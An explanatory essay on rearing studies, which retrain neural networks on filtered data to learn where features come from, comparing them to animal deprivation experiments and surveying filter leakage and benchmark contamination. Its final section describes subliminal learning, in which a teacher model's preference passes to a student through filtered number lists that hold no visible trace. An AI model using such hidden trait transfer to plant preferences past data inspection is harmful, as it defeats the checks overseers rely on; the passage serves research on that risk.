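# When a neural network develops a feature without the training evidence for it: architectural bias or generalization from related data

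## Training a network without the evidence for a feature

A neural network trained on enough text comes to treat singular and plural subjects differently, and one trained on enough photographs comes to respond to faces, although nobody programs either feature into it. To find out where such a feature comes from, researchers can remove the training data that seems to teach it and train a new network on the rest. Experiments that train a network from scratch on deliberately altered data for this purpose are called rearing studies. The name recalls an older practice in biology of raising an animal without some experience to see which behaviours develop anyway.

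If the distinction still appears after the removal, it may come from the network's design, from related material left in the data, or from examples that the removal missed.

### What a network is made of

The parts are easiest to see in a very small network. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed one with two layers, which computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Here x is a list of numbers that encodes an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. W₁ is a table of numbers that turns x into a second list, h = W₁x. The entries of h are the activations of the network's hidden units, and h is the network's internal representation of the input. A second table, W₂, turns h into the output ŷ.

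The architecture is the network's fixed structure, which includes how many layers and units there are, how they connect, and what operation each performs. The weights are the numbers in W₁ and W₂, and they usually start at random values set by a number called the seed. The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to lower, here the average squared difference between ŷ and the correct answer y. The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce this error. The data are the pairs of x and y.

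A language model has the same ingredients on a larger scale. Its data are text, and its objective rewards it for giving a high probability to the actual next word. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues trained two architectures, an LSTM and a transformer, on the same text. An LSTM reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, while in a transformer each position can draw directly on every earlier one. They kept the two models close in size, at 68 and 67 million weights, so that size alone would not explain a difference in results.

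### Features and abilities

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "the subject is plural" or "there is a face here". The network may represent it in a single unit or in a direction in its activations, which is a weighted sum over many units. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "feature" for both the internal component and the property it stands for. They recommend the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the component and "content" for the property. Here, "feature" means the content. The distinction matters in a rearing study because two networks with different starting weights may use different units for the same property, so a researcher comparing them has to search each network for the property.

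Whether a model has an ability depends on its behaviour, not on how it works internally. For example, a language model has the ability to make verbs agree with their subjects if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after a plural subject.

Researchers usually look for a feature with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from the network's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, and that an unsuccessful probe does not show that the information is absent. Their definition of a feature is stricter than the one above because the activation must also influence behaviour connected with the property, not just predict the property. To establish this influence, a researcher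 has to raise or suppress the activation and see whether the output changes.

A network can have the feature and lack the ability. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, followed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights. At many points along the way they gave it prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compared two things: whether a probe could recover the number of the subject from the model's last hidden state, and whether the model itself favoured the right verb. By step 512, less than one percent of the way through training, the probe was nearly perfect, while the model's own choices were still at chance. A probe that had only the words of the prompt to go on stayed near chance too, so the probe was not just picking up surface cues. The explanation lies in the last set of weights, which converts the hidden state into a score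 for each word. Those weights also have to learn, and early on they lag behind. The lag shrinks as training goes on, so this particular gap is mainly a worry for networks tested early. A gap can exist in finished models as well: *Inside-Out* is a study of what its title page calls hidden knowledge, 

the case in which some function of a model's internal state ranks the possible answers to a factual question more accurately than any function of its outputs, and *Inside-Out* (2025) presents strong evidence that such cases occur.

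A network can also have the ability without the expected feature. In the small network described earlier, W₁ can be replaced by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel in the product, so every output stays the same, but the hidden representation h may look quite different. Braun and colleagues showed this with a network that places items in a hierarchy. They chose weights for which the hidden representations of the items, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant, and the network still solves the task perfectly. If the network must also tolerate random disturbances of its weights, its representations have to reflect the structure of the task. Without a requirement like this, unchanged behaviour is weak evidence for an unchanged feature, so a rearing study has to make clear whether it measured behaviour or the feature.

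### The steps of a rearing study

An experimenter first chooses a target feature. Patil and colleagues' targets included agreement between a subject and verb separated by a prepositional phrase, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The verb has to agree with "sketch", but the nearest noun is the plural "lights".

Direct evidence for this target consists of training sentences whose subject has a prepositional phrase attached. Sentences without such a subject are indirect evidence if they still help the network acquire the construction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having properties that are informative about the missing construction. Two plausible candidates are "The sketch doesn't appear", which shows a verb agreeing with its subject, and "She bought a sketch of lights", which shows that a phrase like "of lights" belongs to the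 noun before it. A network that learned both regularities could combine them to handle the unseen case.

The next step is to apply a filter, a rule that picks out the direct evidence. Patil and colleagues ran a parser, a program that labels the grammatical relations in a sentence, over about three million sentences of English Wikipedia. Their filter then discarded every sentence in which the subject of a verb was a noun with a prepositional phrase attached. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, because a single overlooked type of example could spoil the experiment. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) follows the same policy and also reports a manual inspection of a random sample of the filtered text. The filter for prepositional phrases removed 18.5 percent of the sentences, whereas the two filters in the *Unified Assessment* removed 0.22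 and 0.067 percent.

Removing sentences makes the corpus smaller, and a network might do worse simply because it had less training data. Patil and colleagues therefore cut all their corpora, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million sentences each. The number of words still differed by up to about 4 percent, because some filters remove long sentences more often than short ones.

The experimenter then trains new networks from scratch, because a network that has already seen the removed sentences may retain what it learned from them. Two networks can also differ only because of their random starting weights, so Patil and colleagues trained each architecture on each of 16 corpora with five seeds, for 160 networks in all. Dai and colleagues controlled this variation more tightly by comparing each retrained network with one trained on the full corpus with the same starting weights, data order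 and settings.

*Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) argues that the comparison supports a causal conclusion, because if networks trained on the altered corpus consistently differ from those trained on the original, the alteration is responsible for the difference. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use the same design but want the filtered network to fail. Its failure confirms that the removed sentences taught the property, and they can then check whether a method for tracing influential training examples finds those sentences. They concede that this rests on an idealization. A network may piece together a property from many sentences, none of which contains it, and then no filter isolates its source completely.

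The procedure can also be applied outside language. In vision, for example, researchers have trained a network on photographs without faces and then looked for units that respond selectively to faces.

### Scoring with minimal pairs

For grammar, the standard test uses minimal pairs. A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ as little as possible. Linguists mark the ungrammatical member with an asterisk:

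- A sketch of lights doesn't appear.
- *A sketch of lights don't appear.

A language model assigns a probability to each sentence as a whole. Write s(x) for the logarithm of that probability. The margin of the pair is then

m = s(grammatical) − s(ungrammatical)

and the model gets the pair right if m is greater than zero. Accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing would give 50 percent. The most widely used collection, *BLiMP* (2019), has 67 types of pair in 12 categories, with 1,000 pairs of each type. To measure the effect of a filter, Patil and colleagues subtract the average accuracy of the full-data networks from that of the filtered ones, on the type of pair that the filter targets.

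*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) argues that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical also tests whether it can handle the word "grammatical". A model that had never seen the word in training could have the same grasp of sentence structure and be unable to answer. The probability of a single sentence is also limited evidence of grammaticality, because it depends on what the sentence is about as well as on whether it is well formed. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. A good pair of test sentences keeps the message nearly constant, so that grammar accounts for most of the difference in probability.

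Some critics object that speakers can judge a sentence without seeing the other member of its minimal pair, and that if a model has real grammatical competence, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that such a cut-off need not exist even for a model that has the grammar right, because some grammatical sentences express unlikely messages and so get lower probabilities than some ungrammatical ones. This seems a sufficient defense of the method. But minimal pairs test an ability, and finding out about the feature still requires examining the network's internals.

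### Survival and loss

"Null result" can mean either of two opposite findings: that removing the evidence had no effect, so the network still has the ability, or that the feature did not appear, so the ability is gone. "Positive" and "negative" are also ambiguous. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, count success after a removal as a positive result, but a statistician comparing networks trained with and without the evidence might find no difference and call the result null.

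Survival and loss are safer terms. Survival means that the feature or ability still appears after its direct evidence is removed, and loss means that it is weaker or absent. A network trained on filtered data that scores well above chance (50 percent) but below its full-data counterpart has kept part of the ability and lost part of it, so a report of the outcome needs to compare the network with both. Accuracy can also hide a loss, because it measures only which sentence of a pair scores higher. A network may keep every answer right while the margins between the two scores shrink. Patil and colleagues found that filtering generally moved these margins towards zero, even though accuracy for most constructions fell only a little.

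### The learner and its environment

If a network still develops an ability after the direct evidence for it is removed from the training data, the cause could be the network's design, related data, or direct evidence left in by mistake. To lay out these possibilities, it helps to divide any learning situation, as Warstadt and Bowman do, into a learner, with its inductive bias, and an environment. Inductive bias is everything about a learner, apart from its data, that makes it prefer one generalization to another.

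| Learner (inductive bias) | Learning environment |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Modality of input (text, images, sound) |
| Learning algorithm | Quantity of data |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step) | Data distribution (domain) |
| Memory | Order of presentation |

The list is not meant to be complete. The starting weights and the training objective are also part of the learner, so architecture is only one of several factors on that side. Even when the learner alone explains why a feature develops without its training evidence, the architecture may not be the cause.

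Related data and overlooked direct evidence are both part of the network's environment, and their effects are hard to tell apart. Sindlinger and colleagues say that the networks in the filtered-corpus studies of grammar may have generalized, but that leftover combinations of neighbouring words may instead have kept their accuracy somewhat above chance.

Comparing a network trained on the full data with one trained on the filtered data cannot show how much the learner contributed to a feature, because only the data differ. If both networks develop the feature, the removed sentences were not necessary for this learner, given everything else it saw. To find out how much the learner contributed, researchers have to change the learner while holding the data fixed, or remove the suspected indirect evidence as well. Even then, they may not be able to attribute the feature to the learner or the data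 alone, since a sentence counts as indirect evidence only for a learner that can use it.

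## The inference from survival, as first drawn from deprived animals

Biologists argued about this kind of inference long before anyone trained a network on filtered text. Around the time of the Second World War, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, the study of animal behaviour as a product of evolution. They thought animal behaviour contains fixed units that biologists can compare across species, as anatomists compare bones. To make these comparisons, they had to know which behaviours were innate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), the early ethologists looked for behaviour that keeps a constant form, occurs throughout the species, develops in animals raised alone, and appears fully formed in animals that have had no chance to practise it.

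Raising animals alone therefore became an important method. In a deprivation experiment, the experimenter raises an animal with no chance to learn a behaviour, then presents the stimulus that normally brings it out. For example, a songbird might grow up without hearing another member of its species. If it still sang the species' typical song the following spring, the early ethologists called the song innate. Later experimenters extended the method well beyond birdsong, and some have raised monkeys that never saw a face. A rearing study applies the same plan to a neural network by filtering its training corpus, and readers may be inclined to call a feature innate if the network still develops it.

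### The stickleback that has never seen a rival

Lorenz (1965), in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, defended the method against its critics, using the stickleback as one example. In the breeding season, the male of this small fish has a red belly and attacks other males that have one. An experimenter raises a male that never sees a red-bellied rival, then shows it one, or a dummy with a red underside. If the fish responds with the usual fighting behaviour of its species, Lorenz concludes that it has innate information about its natural environment, because it had no opportunity to learn what a rival looks like.

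Lorenz did not conclude that a behaviour must be learned when a deprived animal fails to show it. *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors* (Senchuk, 1986) quotes his reasons. If the deprived fish ignores the dummy, males may normally learn to recognise their rivals, but there are other possible explanations. The experimenter meant to withhold only information, but may have accidentally withheld what Lorenz called "building stones", which the animal needs to develop normally whether or not they teach it anything. Too little light, for instance, might damage a growing fish's eyes. Or the fish may be able to recognise a rival, but the test lacks some other condition that releases fighting. If males fought only near their own nests, a male in a bare tank would not fight even if he recognised the dummy as a rival.

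On Lorenz's account, a behaviour that survives deprivation is evidence of innate information, but a lack of learning is only one possible explanation for a behaviour that is lost. Experimenters still try to avoid depriving animals of too much. *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (2024) addresses the 1688 question of whether a person born blind who gained sight would recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. The experimenters kept chicks from seeing anything until the test. They chose this species partly because chicks hatch with mature senses and can be tested within hours, before a long deprivation can impair their development. The chicks recognised the objects, and by the same argument Lorenz used, visual experience cannot have taught them to match sight with touch, because they had never seen anything.

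Senchuk points out that the inference from survival has its own weakness, because the experimenter may have failed to withhold something the animal could learn from. For example, Lorenz saw that an animal may learn during the test itself, by what he called "flashlike" conditioning, so quickly that the experimenter mistakes the result for something the animal already knew. Suppose the first dummy a stickleback meets is red underneath. The fish may arrive with only a response to red, and learn during the test that the red belongs below. If it then ignored a dummy with a red back, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the whole pattern was innate. Showing some of the fish the red-backed dummy first would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

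As Senchuk notes, this is only a partial problem for the method, since the fish still needed no lesson to respond to red. Repeated testing could make it worse, because each test also gives the animal experience it can learn from. Verplanck (1955), in *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?*, describes the courtship of the same species, in which the male zigzags towards an egg-laden female and leads her to his nest. If an experimenter studied this by showing males a female in a glass tube, with an empty tube as the control, a male might start to court the empty tube after enough trials because a female had so often been in it. The control would then be useless.

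### What isolation leaves in place

In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published a critique of Lorenz that put the ethologists on the defensive. Part of it concerned the deprivation experiment. Saying that an animal was "raised in isolation" leaves open what it was isolated from. If a behaviour still develops, the experiment shows that it doesn't need the particular things the experimenter withheld. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lehrman objected when ethologists went further and called the behaviour innate without qualification. He also collected studies of behaviours that appear in isolated animals and look the same across a species, but depend on feedback from the surroundings as they develop.

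The two camps met in Paris the following year, and *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (Kohn, 2024) gives part of their debate in English. Lorenz brought what he considered pure cases. Some flies emerge without a proper head, with their eyes tucked inside the thorax, but they still make eye-cleaning movements where the eyes should have been. This is good evidence against the idea that a fly learns to clean its eyes by practice, because these flies' legs never reach an eye. It doesn't rule out every contribution from the fly's earlier development.

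Otto Koehler, a German ethologist and friend of Lorenz, defended isolation in more general terms. He argued that if several isolated animals all behave in the same way, the behaviour must rest on heredity. But animals raised in the same kind of isolation share an environment as well as a species, so their agreement cannot separate the effects of the two. The geneticist Helen Spurway compared rearing in isolation to growing plants in one kind of experimental garden. Botanists plant specimens from different places side by side in such a garden, and if the plants still differ, they attribute the difference to heredity. This doesn't show that the plants can grow without the garden's soil, water and light. The inference depends on comparing two kinds of plant in a shared environment, and raising a single kind of animal in a single kind of cage provides no such comparison.

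Lehrman made a further distinction in Paris that is directly relevant to networks. A young bearded tit performs a display before it has grown the feathers that the display shows off. Lehrman agreed that nobody could claim the bird must learn this movement. He denied that the movement must therefore come ready-made from a centre in the brain, since other parts of development, such as the growth of muscles and of sensation in the skin, might contribute. "The animal did not learn it" and "the animal's nervous system contains it from the start" are separate claims. In his view, an isolation experiment can show that some kinds of experience are irrelevant to a behaviour, but it does not show where in the animal, or at what age, the behaviour originates.

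Tinbergen later accepted much of this. By 1963 he regarded the word "innate" as harmful to research on behaviour, and he accepted that the result of a deprivation experiment can only be "formulated correctly in negative terms", by stating which aspect of the environment the experiment had shown not to be influential. Even that is slightly too strong, because an experiment that removes one factor and finds the behaviour intact shows only that the animal did not need the factor. The factor may still have an influence when it is present, for instance by speeding up development or by doing something that another factor does in its absence.

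Lorenz conceded less. *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz* describes how he had sharply separated innate from learned components of behaviour from early on, with no transitions between them. In his 1965 book, Lorenz wrote that Tinbergen and many other ethologists had dropped the word "innate" for terminological reasons but were still fully aware that two independent processes adapt behaviour: evolution, and modification during an individual's life. He did revise his own position, applying "innate" to inherited information instead of whole behaviours. He has a point, since even a critic who rejects the word can accept that natural selection and individual learning are different. The dispute was over whether raising an animal without a certain experience can show which of them produced a given behaviour.

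### Experience that nobody had thought to remove

Lehrman's objection would matter in practice only if some isolated animals were still receiving relevant experience. In Paris, Theodore Schneirla, who had supervised Lehrman's doctorate, suggested looking early in development. He said that an animal's own activity at that stage can produce experience that is not learning in the usual sense but still has effects that matter later. He urged ethologists to start their observations in the egg.

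The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb did this with mallards. A mallard parent uses an assembly call to lead its ducklings out of the nest. At hatching, ducklings strongly prefer this call to those of other species, even if their eggs were incubated in isolation. A reader of Lorenz would have called the preference innate. *Developmental and dynamic systems*, a 2026 review, recounts that Gottlieb instead asked what a duckling normally experiences before it hatches. He observed that ducklings begin to vocalise inside the egg, so an embryo incubated alone still hears its own voice.

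Gottlieb then prevented embryos from vocalising, and according to the review this eliminated their preference for the parental call. His own summaries describe a somewhat weaker effect, but in both accounts the ducklings' own voices made a difference. In another version of the experiment, he played a chicken's call to muted embryos incubating in isolation, and after hatching they preferred the chicken call.

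The experiment with the chicken call also helps answer an objection that Lorenz could have raised. A muted duckling might show no preference because muting the embryo caused some general harm. In that case, hearing its own calls would be necessary for normal development but would not teach the duckling which call to prefer. However, the muted ducklings that had heard the chicken call could evidently still hear, tell calls apart and form a preference. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation, although a narrower effect on the developing ear remains possible.

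In the vocabulary of rearing studies, Gottlieb removed first the direct and then the indirect evidence for a duckling's preference for the parental call. The direct evidence was the call itself. Incubating the ducklings in isolation removed it, and the preference survived. The indirect evidence was the duckling's own voice, which sounds different from the parental call but helps the duckling develop the preference. When Gottlieb removed that too, the preference weakened. Anyone who had stopped after the isolated incubation would have correctly reported that the preference survived, but wrongly concluded that it developed without relevant experience.

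Something about ducklings must still contribute to the preference, because a duckling that has heard only its own voice goes on to prefer the call of an adult. Gottlieb's result indicates that ducklings have a way of getting from hearing one sound to preferring another, rather than the ready-made preference that the isolation experiment had suggested.

Josh Wallman reported a similar surprise in 1979 with a much smaller deprivation. He covered the feet of newly hatched chicks so that they could not see their toes, and the chicks later responded abnormally to mealworms, which chicks normally eat. Toes are small, thin, moving things near the ground, and a chick raised alone in a bare box can still see its own. An experimenter who wanted to deprive a chick of experience relevant to worms would withhold worms, and perhaps anything else small and edible, but few would think to cover the toes.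 Wallman's result is weaker evidence about learning than Gottlieb's, because covering the feet might also disturb a chick in other ways, but it is still a reason not to assume that a bare box contains nothing relevant to worms.

### The spotted eggshell

Senchuk used a thought experiment to turn this sort of case into a general objection. In it, a chick embryo's eggshell has red spots on the inside, and the embryo becomes conditioned to peck at them. After hatching, the chick pecks at tiny red seeds the first time it sees them. The spots have no causal connection with the seeds, but they are functionally equivalent for the chick, and practice on the spots carries over to the seeds.

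Lorenz answered cases of learning in the egg by proposing an "innate schoolmarm", his half-joking name for a teaching mechanism that evolution has built into the animal. If a chick learns to peck at seeds from something inside its own egg, then its genes must have produced the conditions for that learning, so the behaviour counts as innate even though it is learned. This has some appeal as an account of the real ducklings, because a mallard embryo learns from mallard sounds it makes itself, and natural selection might plausibly have kept such an arrangement. But Lorenz's answer changes the meaning of "innate". The word first meant that the animal needs no relevant experience, which isolation was supposed to test. Under the new meaning, an innate behaviour may need quite specific experience, and a researcher has to find that experience before deciding whether the animal's genes produced the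 conditions for it.

Senchuk then supposes that the red spots appear only when the temperature outside the egg stays within certain limits. The chick would then have learned its pecking partly from a mechanism in the egg and partly from the weather, so it is no longer obvious whether the pecking is innate or acquired. He asks whether a deprivation experiment could settle the question, and considers two ways of running it.

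The experimenter could deprive the embryo of the spots by changing the temperature, but this might also upset other processes in the egg, including the schoolmarm. So Senchuk supposes that a slight dose of radiation removes only the spots. The chick does not learn to peck at small red things, and when the experimenter puts the spots back, it does not peck at them straight away. By the rules of the deprivation experiment, there is no evidence that the pecking is innate, although it is innate on Lorenz's schoolmarm account.

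Alternatively, the experimenter could leave the egg alone and keep all small red objects away from the hatchling for a time. When seeds finally appear, the chick pecks at once. By the same rules the pecking is innate, although the chick learned it before hatching with the help of the outside temperature. So whether the pecking counts as innate depends on when the deprivation starts, even though chicks normally come to peck in the same way in both versions.

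A defender of the method might reply that the two kinds of learning in the egg should be treated differently. A chick that hears its mother's song through the shell learns from the same thing it will later respond to, so its response should not be called innate. The red spots have nothing to do with seeds, so pecking that comes from the spots might still count as innate. Senchuk doubts this distinction, because the temperatures that produce the spots may also be the ones at which red seeds and insects are available. The spots would then carry information about the food supply outside, although no seed caused them. He compares this to a teacher who prepares pupils for lions and tigers with pictures and some commentary, without bringing in the animals.

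Senchuk admits that the example is far-fetched, but replies that its mere possibility shows that the deprivation experiment can, in principle, wrongly identify a behaviour as innate. He answers the complaint that such behaviours may never have existed by saying that nobody can know how common they are, because the deprivation experiment was supposed to be the only indisputable way to rule out learning. The first reply is sound but establishes little, since most experimental methods can go wrong in principle. The second seems too pessimistic. Gottlieb found a real case of much the same kind by observing what the embryos experienced and then running a further deprivation experiment, so a second experiment can reveal an error that the first cannot detect on its own.

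### The argument in numbered steps

The reasoning that Lorenz applied to the stickleback has a general form, which fits a network as well as a fish:

1. The experimenter removed all direct evidence for the feature.
2. The test supplied none.
3. Nothing left in the data supports the feature.
4. Therefore the learner's design explains the feature.

For an animal, "the data" means everything it experiences before the test. Linguists have used the same form of argument without raising anyone in isolation. Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear doesn't contain enough evidence to settle the grammar of their language. Since children reliably acquire the grammar anyway, he concluded that they must have innate knowledge of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, if he is right, every normal childhood is a deprivation experiment. Chomsky's argument depends even more on the third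 premise, because nobody has controlled what the children hear.

The animal debate weakened the first premise least. An experimenter who controls the tank can keep red-bellied fish out of it, and Lorenz's opponents seldom claimed that one had got in. But the premise depends on a clear definition of direct evidence. If Senchuk's spots count as the same stimulus as the seeds because they affect the chick in the same way, they are direct evidence that the experimenter missed. If direct evidence has to contain the thing the feature is about, the spots are indirect evidence, and the third premise is at fault. The stricter definition is more useful because an experimenter can apply it before knowing which stimuli the learner will treat as equivalent.

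The second premise proved doubtful for animals because, as Lorenz himself pointed out, a living animal can learn from the first trial. An experimenter can limit this problem by varying what different animals see first and looking only at their first responses. Conditioning during the test would then have to be very fast to explain the result.

The third premise was weakened most. It is a claim about everything that remains after the deprivation, so removing one thing cannot establish it. Experimenters had seldom argued for it and simply assumed it, because they could think of nothing in the incubator that would teach a duckling about the parental call. This was weak evidence, since it reflected what humans find relevant. The premise depends on what the particular learner can use, and a duckling can evidently use its own voice.

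Removing the remaining factors one at a time cannot show that none of them supports the feature if the learner has more than one route to it. Suppose that either of two experiences, A or B, is enough to produce the feature. The feature will survive the removal of either one alone, and each experiment will correctly show that the learner can do without the factor removed, yet the feature would disappear if both were missing. Ducklings seem to be in roughly this position, because the review of Gottlieb's work lists several routes to an early preference, including the parental call, a duckling's own voice and the voices of its siblings in neighbouring eggs. To find out whether the feature depends on such a set, the experimenter has to remove all its members together, but then Lorenz's concern about building stones applies again, since a learner deprived of that much may fail for other reasons.

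The step to the conclusion has a difficulty too, even if all three premises are true. Senchuk quotes a comparison by the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, who likened behaviour to an electric current. The strength of a current I depends on the electromotive force E, which the battery supplies, and on the conductivity G of the circuit:

I = G × E

The current in a circuit is the battery's voltage, E, multiplied by the wire's conductance, G. If E is 10 and G is 2, the current is 20, and we can't divide those 20 units into a share from the battery and a share from the wire. Koffka thought the same of an animal's behavior, which its inner conditions and its surroundings determine together. Similarly, a network that develops a feature without direct evidence for it has still been trained on something, so saying that its design explains the feature cannot mean that the design alone produced it.

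Koffka's formula still lets us ask a narrower question, which is what caused a change in the current. If someone keeps the battery and swaps the wire for one that conducts half as well, the current falls from 20 to 10, and the whole fall is due to the wire. Lorenz's stickleback experiment used one kind of fish in one kind of tank, so without a second kind of fish to compare, we can't attribute anything to the fish in this way.

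## Evidence that passes the filter or enters with the test

The argument from survival starts with two premises about the experimenter's own work, that the filter removed all the direct evidence and that the test supplied none. Lorenz could check the first by looking into the tank, but nobody can read three million sentences. The test can also supply evidence, because researchers often look for a feature inside a network with tools that they have to train on examples of what they removed.

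### What a filter misses

The simplest filter is a list of words. It works if the direct evidence always has the same spelling, but it misses misspellings and paraphrases, and many grammatical constructions have no distinctive words. A word list can't pick out subjects with a prepositional phrase, because "of" and "in" also occur elsewhere. A parser can find them, but parsers make mistakes, and in a large corpus even a small error rate leaves many sentences behind. If 0.2 percent of three million sentences contain the target and the parser detects 98 percent of those, the filter removes 5,880 sentences and misses 120, which are called filter leakage.

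Reading a random sample of the filtered text is a weak check. If someone reads 1,000 sentences and finds no example, the true share could be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That would be 9,000 examples, more than the corpus held before filtering. Constructions this rare come up in practice, as in the *Unified Assessment*. Reading the sentences that most resemble the target is more useful.

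A stricter filter removes more of the target but also deletes more sentences that do not contain it. Patil and colleagues chose to over-remove, which suits an experimenter who hopes to show that a feature survives the filtering. If the feature is lost, however, the cause may be the removal of those other sentences.

### Foreign text in English corpora

In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) checked whether the training data of supposedly English-only language models were really all English. Around 2021, several groups had reported that such models did surprisingly well in other languages. The models seemed to have had no direct evidence of those languages, so their performance might have been attributed to an architectural bias toward what languages have in common.

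Researchers ran a language-identification program line by line over six common English corpora. Every corpus contained other languages, with an estimated 300,000 to 406 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each, less than 1 percent of the text. One of the corpora, C4, had already been automatically filtered for English. The filter's errors were rare, but C4 is so large that they still added up to a great deal of text.

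Blevins and Zettlemoyer then read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most were foreign or mixed, and some paired an English sentence with its translation. But in a corpus of stories, 55 of the 200 were plain English, many of them snippets of dialogue, so deleting every flagged line would also have removed some unusual English. They read only flagged lines, so their check doesn't measure how much foreign text the program missed.

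To find out whether the leaked text mattered, Blevins and Zettlemoyer compared its amount in each language with how well the models could label parts of speech in that language. For the larger version of RoBERTa, a 2019 model, the rank correlation was 0.67, and a language's similarity to English predicted performance less well. For another model, T5, the correlation was only 0.13, rising to 0.31 once they controlled for languages not written in the Latin alphabet, whose characters T5 often replaces with a placeholder. This is good evidence that leakage helped RoBERTa and rather thin evidence that it helped T5, though both results are only correlations. They called retraining on verified English the obvious next step, but doubted that anyone could fully control the languages in a corpus of this size.

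A related retraining experiment suggests that the effect of leaked evidence varies by ability. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that leaving out documents that mix two languages lowered translation scores by 56 percent, scores for answering questions across languages by less than 10 percent, and scores for understanding and reasoning hardly at all. Finding leaked evidence therefore doesn't show that it explains why an ability survived the filtering.

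*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) estimates how much English could have leaked into the training data of models that were each trained on a single language. The researchers classified 5,000 sampled lines from each language's corpus and estimated that the 1,000-megabyte corpora contained at most about 1 megabyte of stray English. The smallest corpora with which they measured any alignment between languages held 5 megabytes. Leakage is therefore an unlikely explanation for alignment in models trained on the larger corpora, though a megabyte of English might have more effect on a model that has already learned a great deal from another language. English made up a larger share of the lines in smaller languages, such as 1.54 percent in Swahili.

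### Recent audits

A filter can also fail because it relies on a label attached to the text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on books and records dated up to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and modern editorial notes. When asked about historical events, the model still gave answers that mentioned the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to journals and other serials, whose catalogue date can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass the filter.

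Such slips were rare. Depending on the version of the model and the strictness of the marking, its answers showed knowledge of between 0 and 0.6 percent of later events. But even the best version gave fully correct answers for only 6.2 percent of the events before 1913, which fell within its intended training period. A model that retains so little of its training text cannot show most of the later information that leaked into it. Luo and colleagues make a similar point, having found leaks mainly in the models that were good enough at history to show them. Talkie-1930, a larger model trained on text from before 1931, could name the American president of 1936.

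Software developers face the same problem when they try to keep test questions out of the training data. They usually delete training text that shares long runs of words with a question. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) counted as a duplicate any training item from which a model could learn to solve the test problem, however it was worded. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for the items closest in meaning to each problem, and had a language model judge the matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. None of the standard removal methods caught more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

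The 100 percent figure is uncertain. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly labeled up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicates as duplicates. With a hundred candidates for each problem, errors at that rate would give nearly every problem a false match. A second model rechecked the flagged pairs, so the figure depends on that model's accuracy. The harm from duplicates is clearer. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on merely similar text barely changed accuracy.

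This weakens some claims to have removed contamination. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), researchers deleted every document that shared 13 consecutive words with a test question, retrained from scratch, and concluded that contamination could not explain their result. This unusually thorough procedure did rule out word-for-word memorisation. But when Spiesberger and colleagues applied 13-word matching to the duplicates they had found, it caught 6.1 percent of those for CodeForces and 0.1 percent for MBPP.

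### A preference carried by numbers

All these leaks contain something that a careful reader could recognise. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which there is nothing for the reader to find, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the steps:

1. The experimenter instructs a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
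2. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. The experimenter fine-tunes a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining answers. Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned from a large corpus.
4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues tied the effect to the starting weights that teacher and student share. A short calculation conveys the idea. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after a little training. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the table of how fast each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this step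 points the same way as the teacher's, we take the inner product of the two:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

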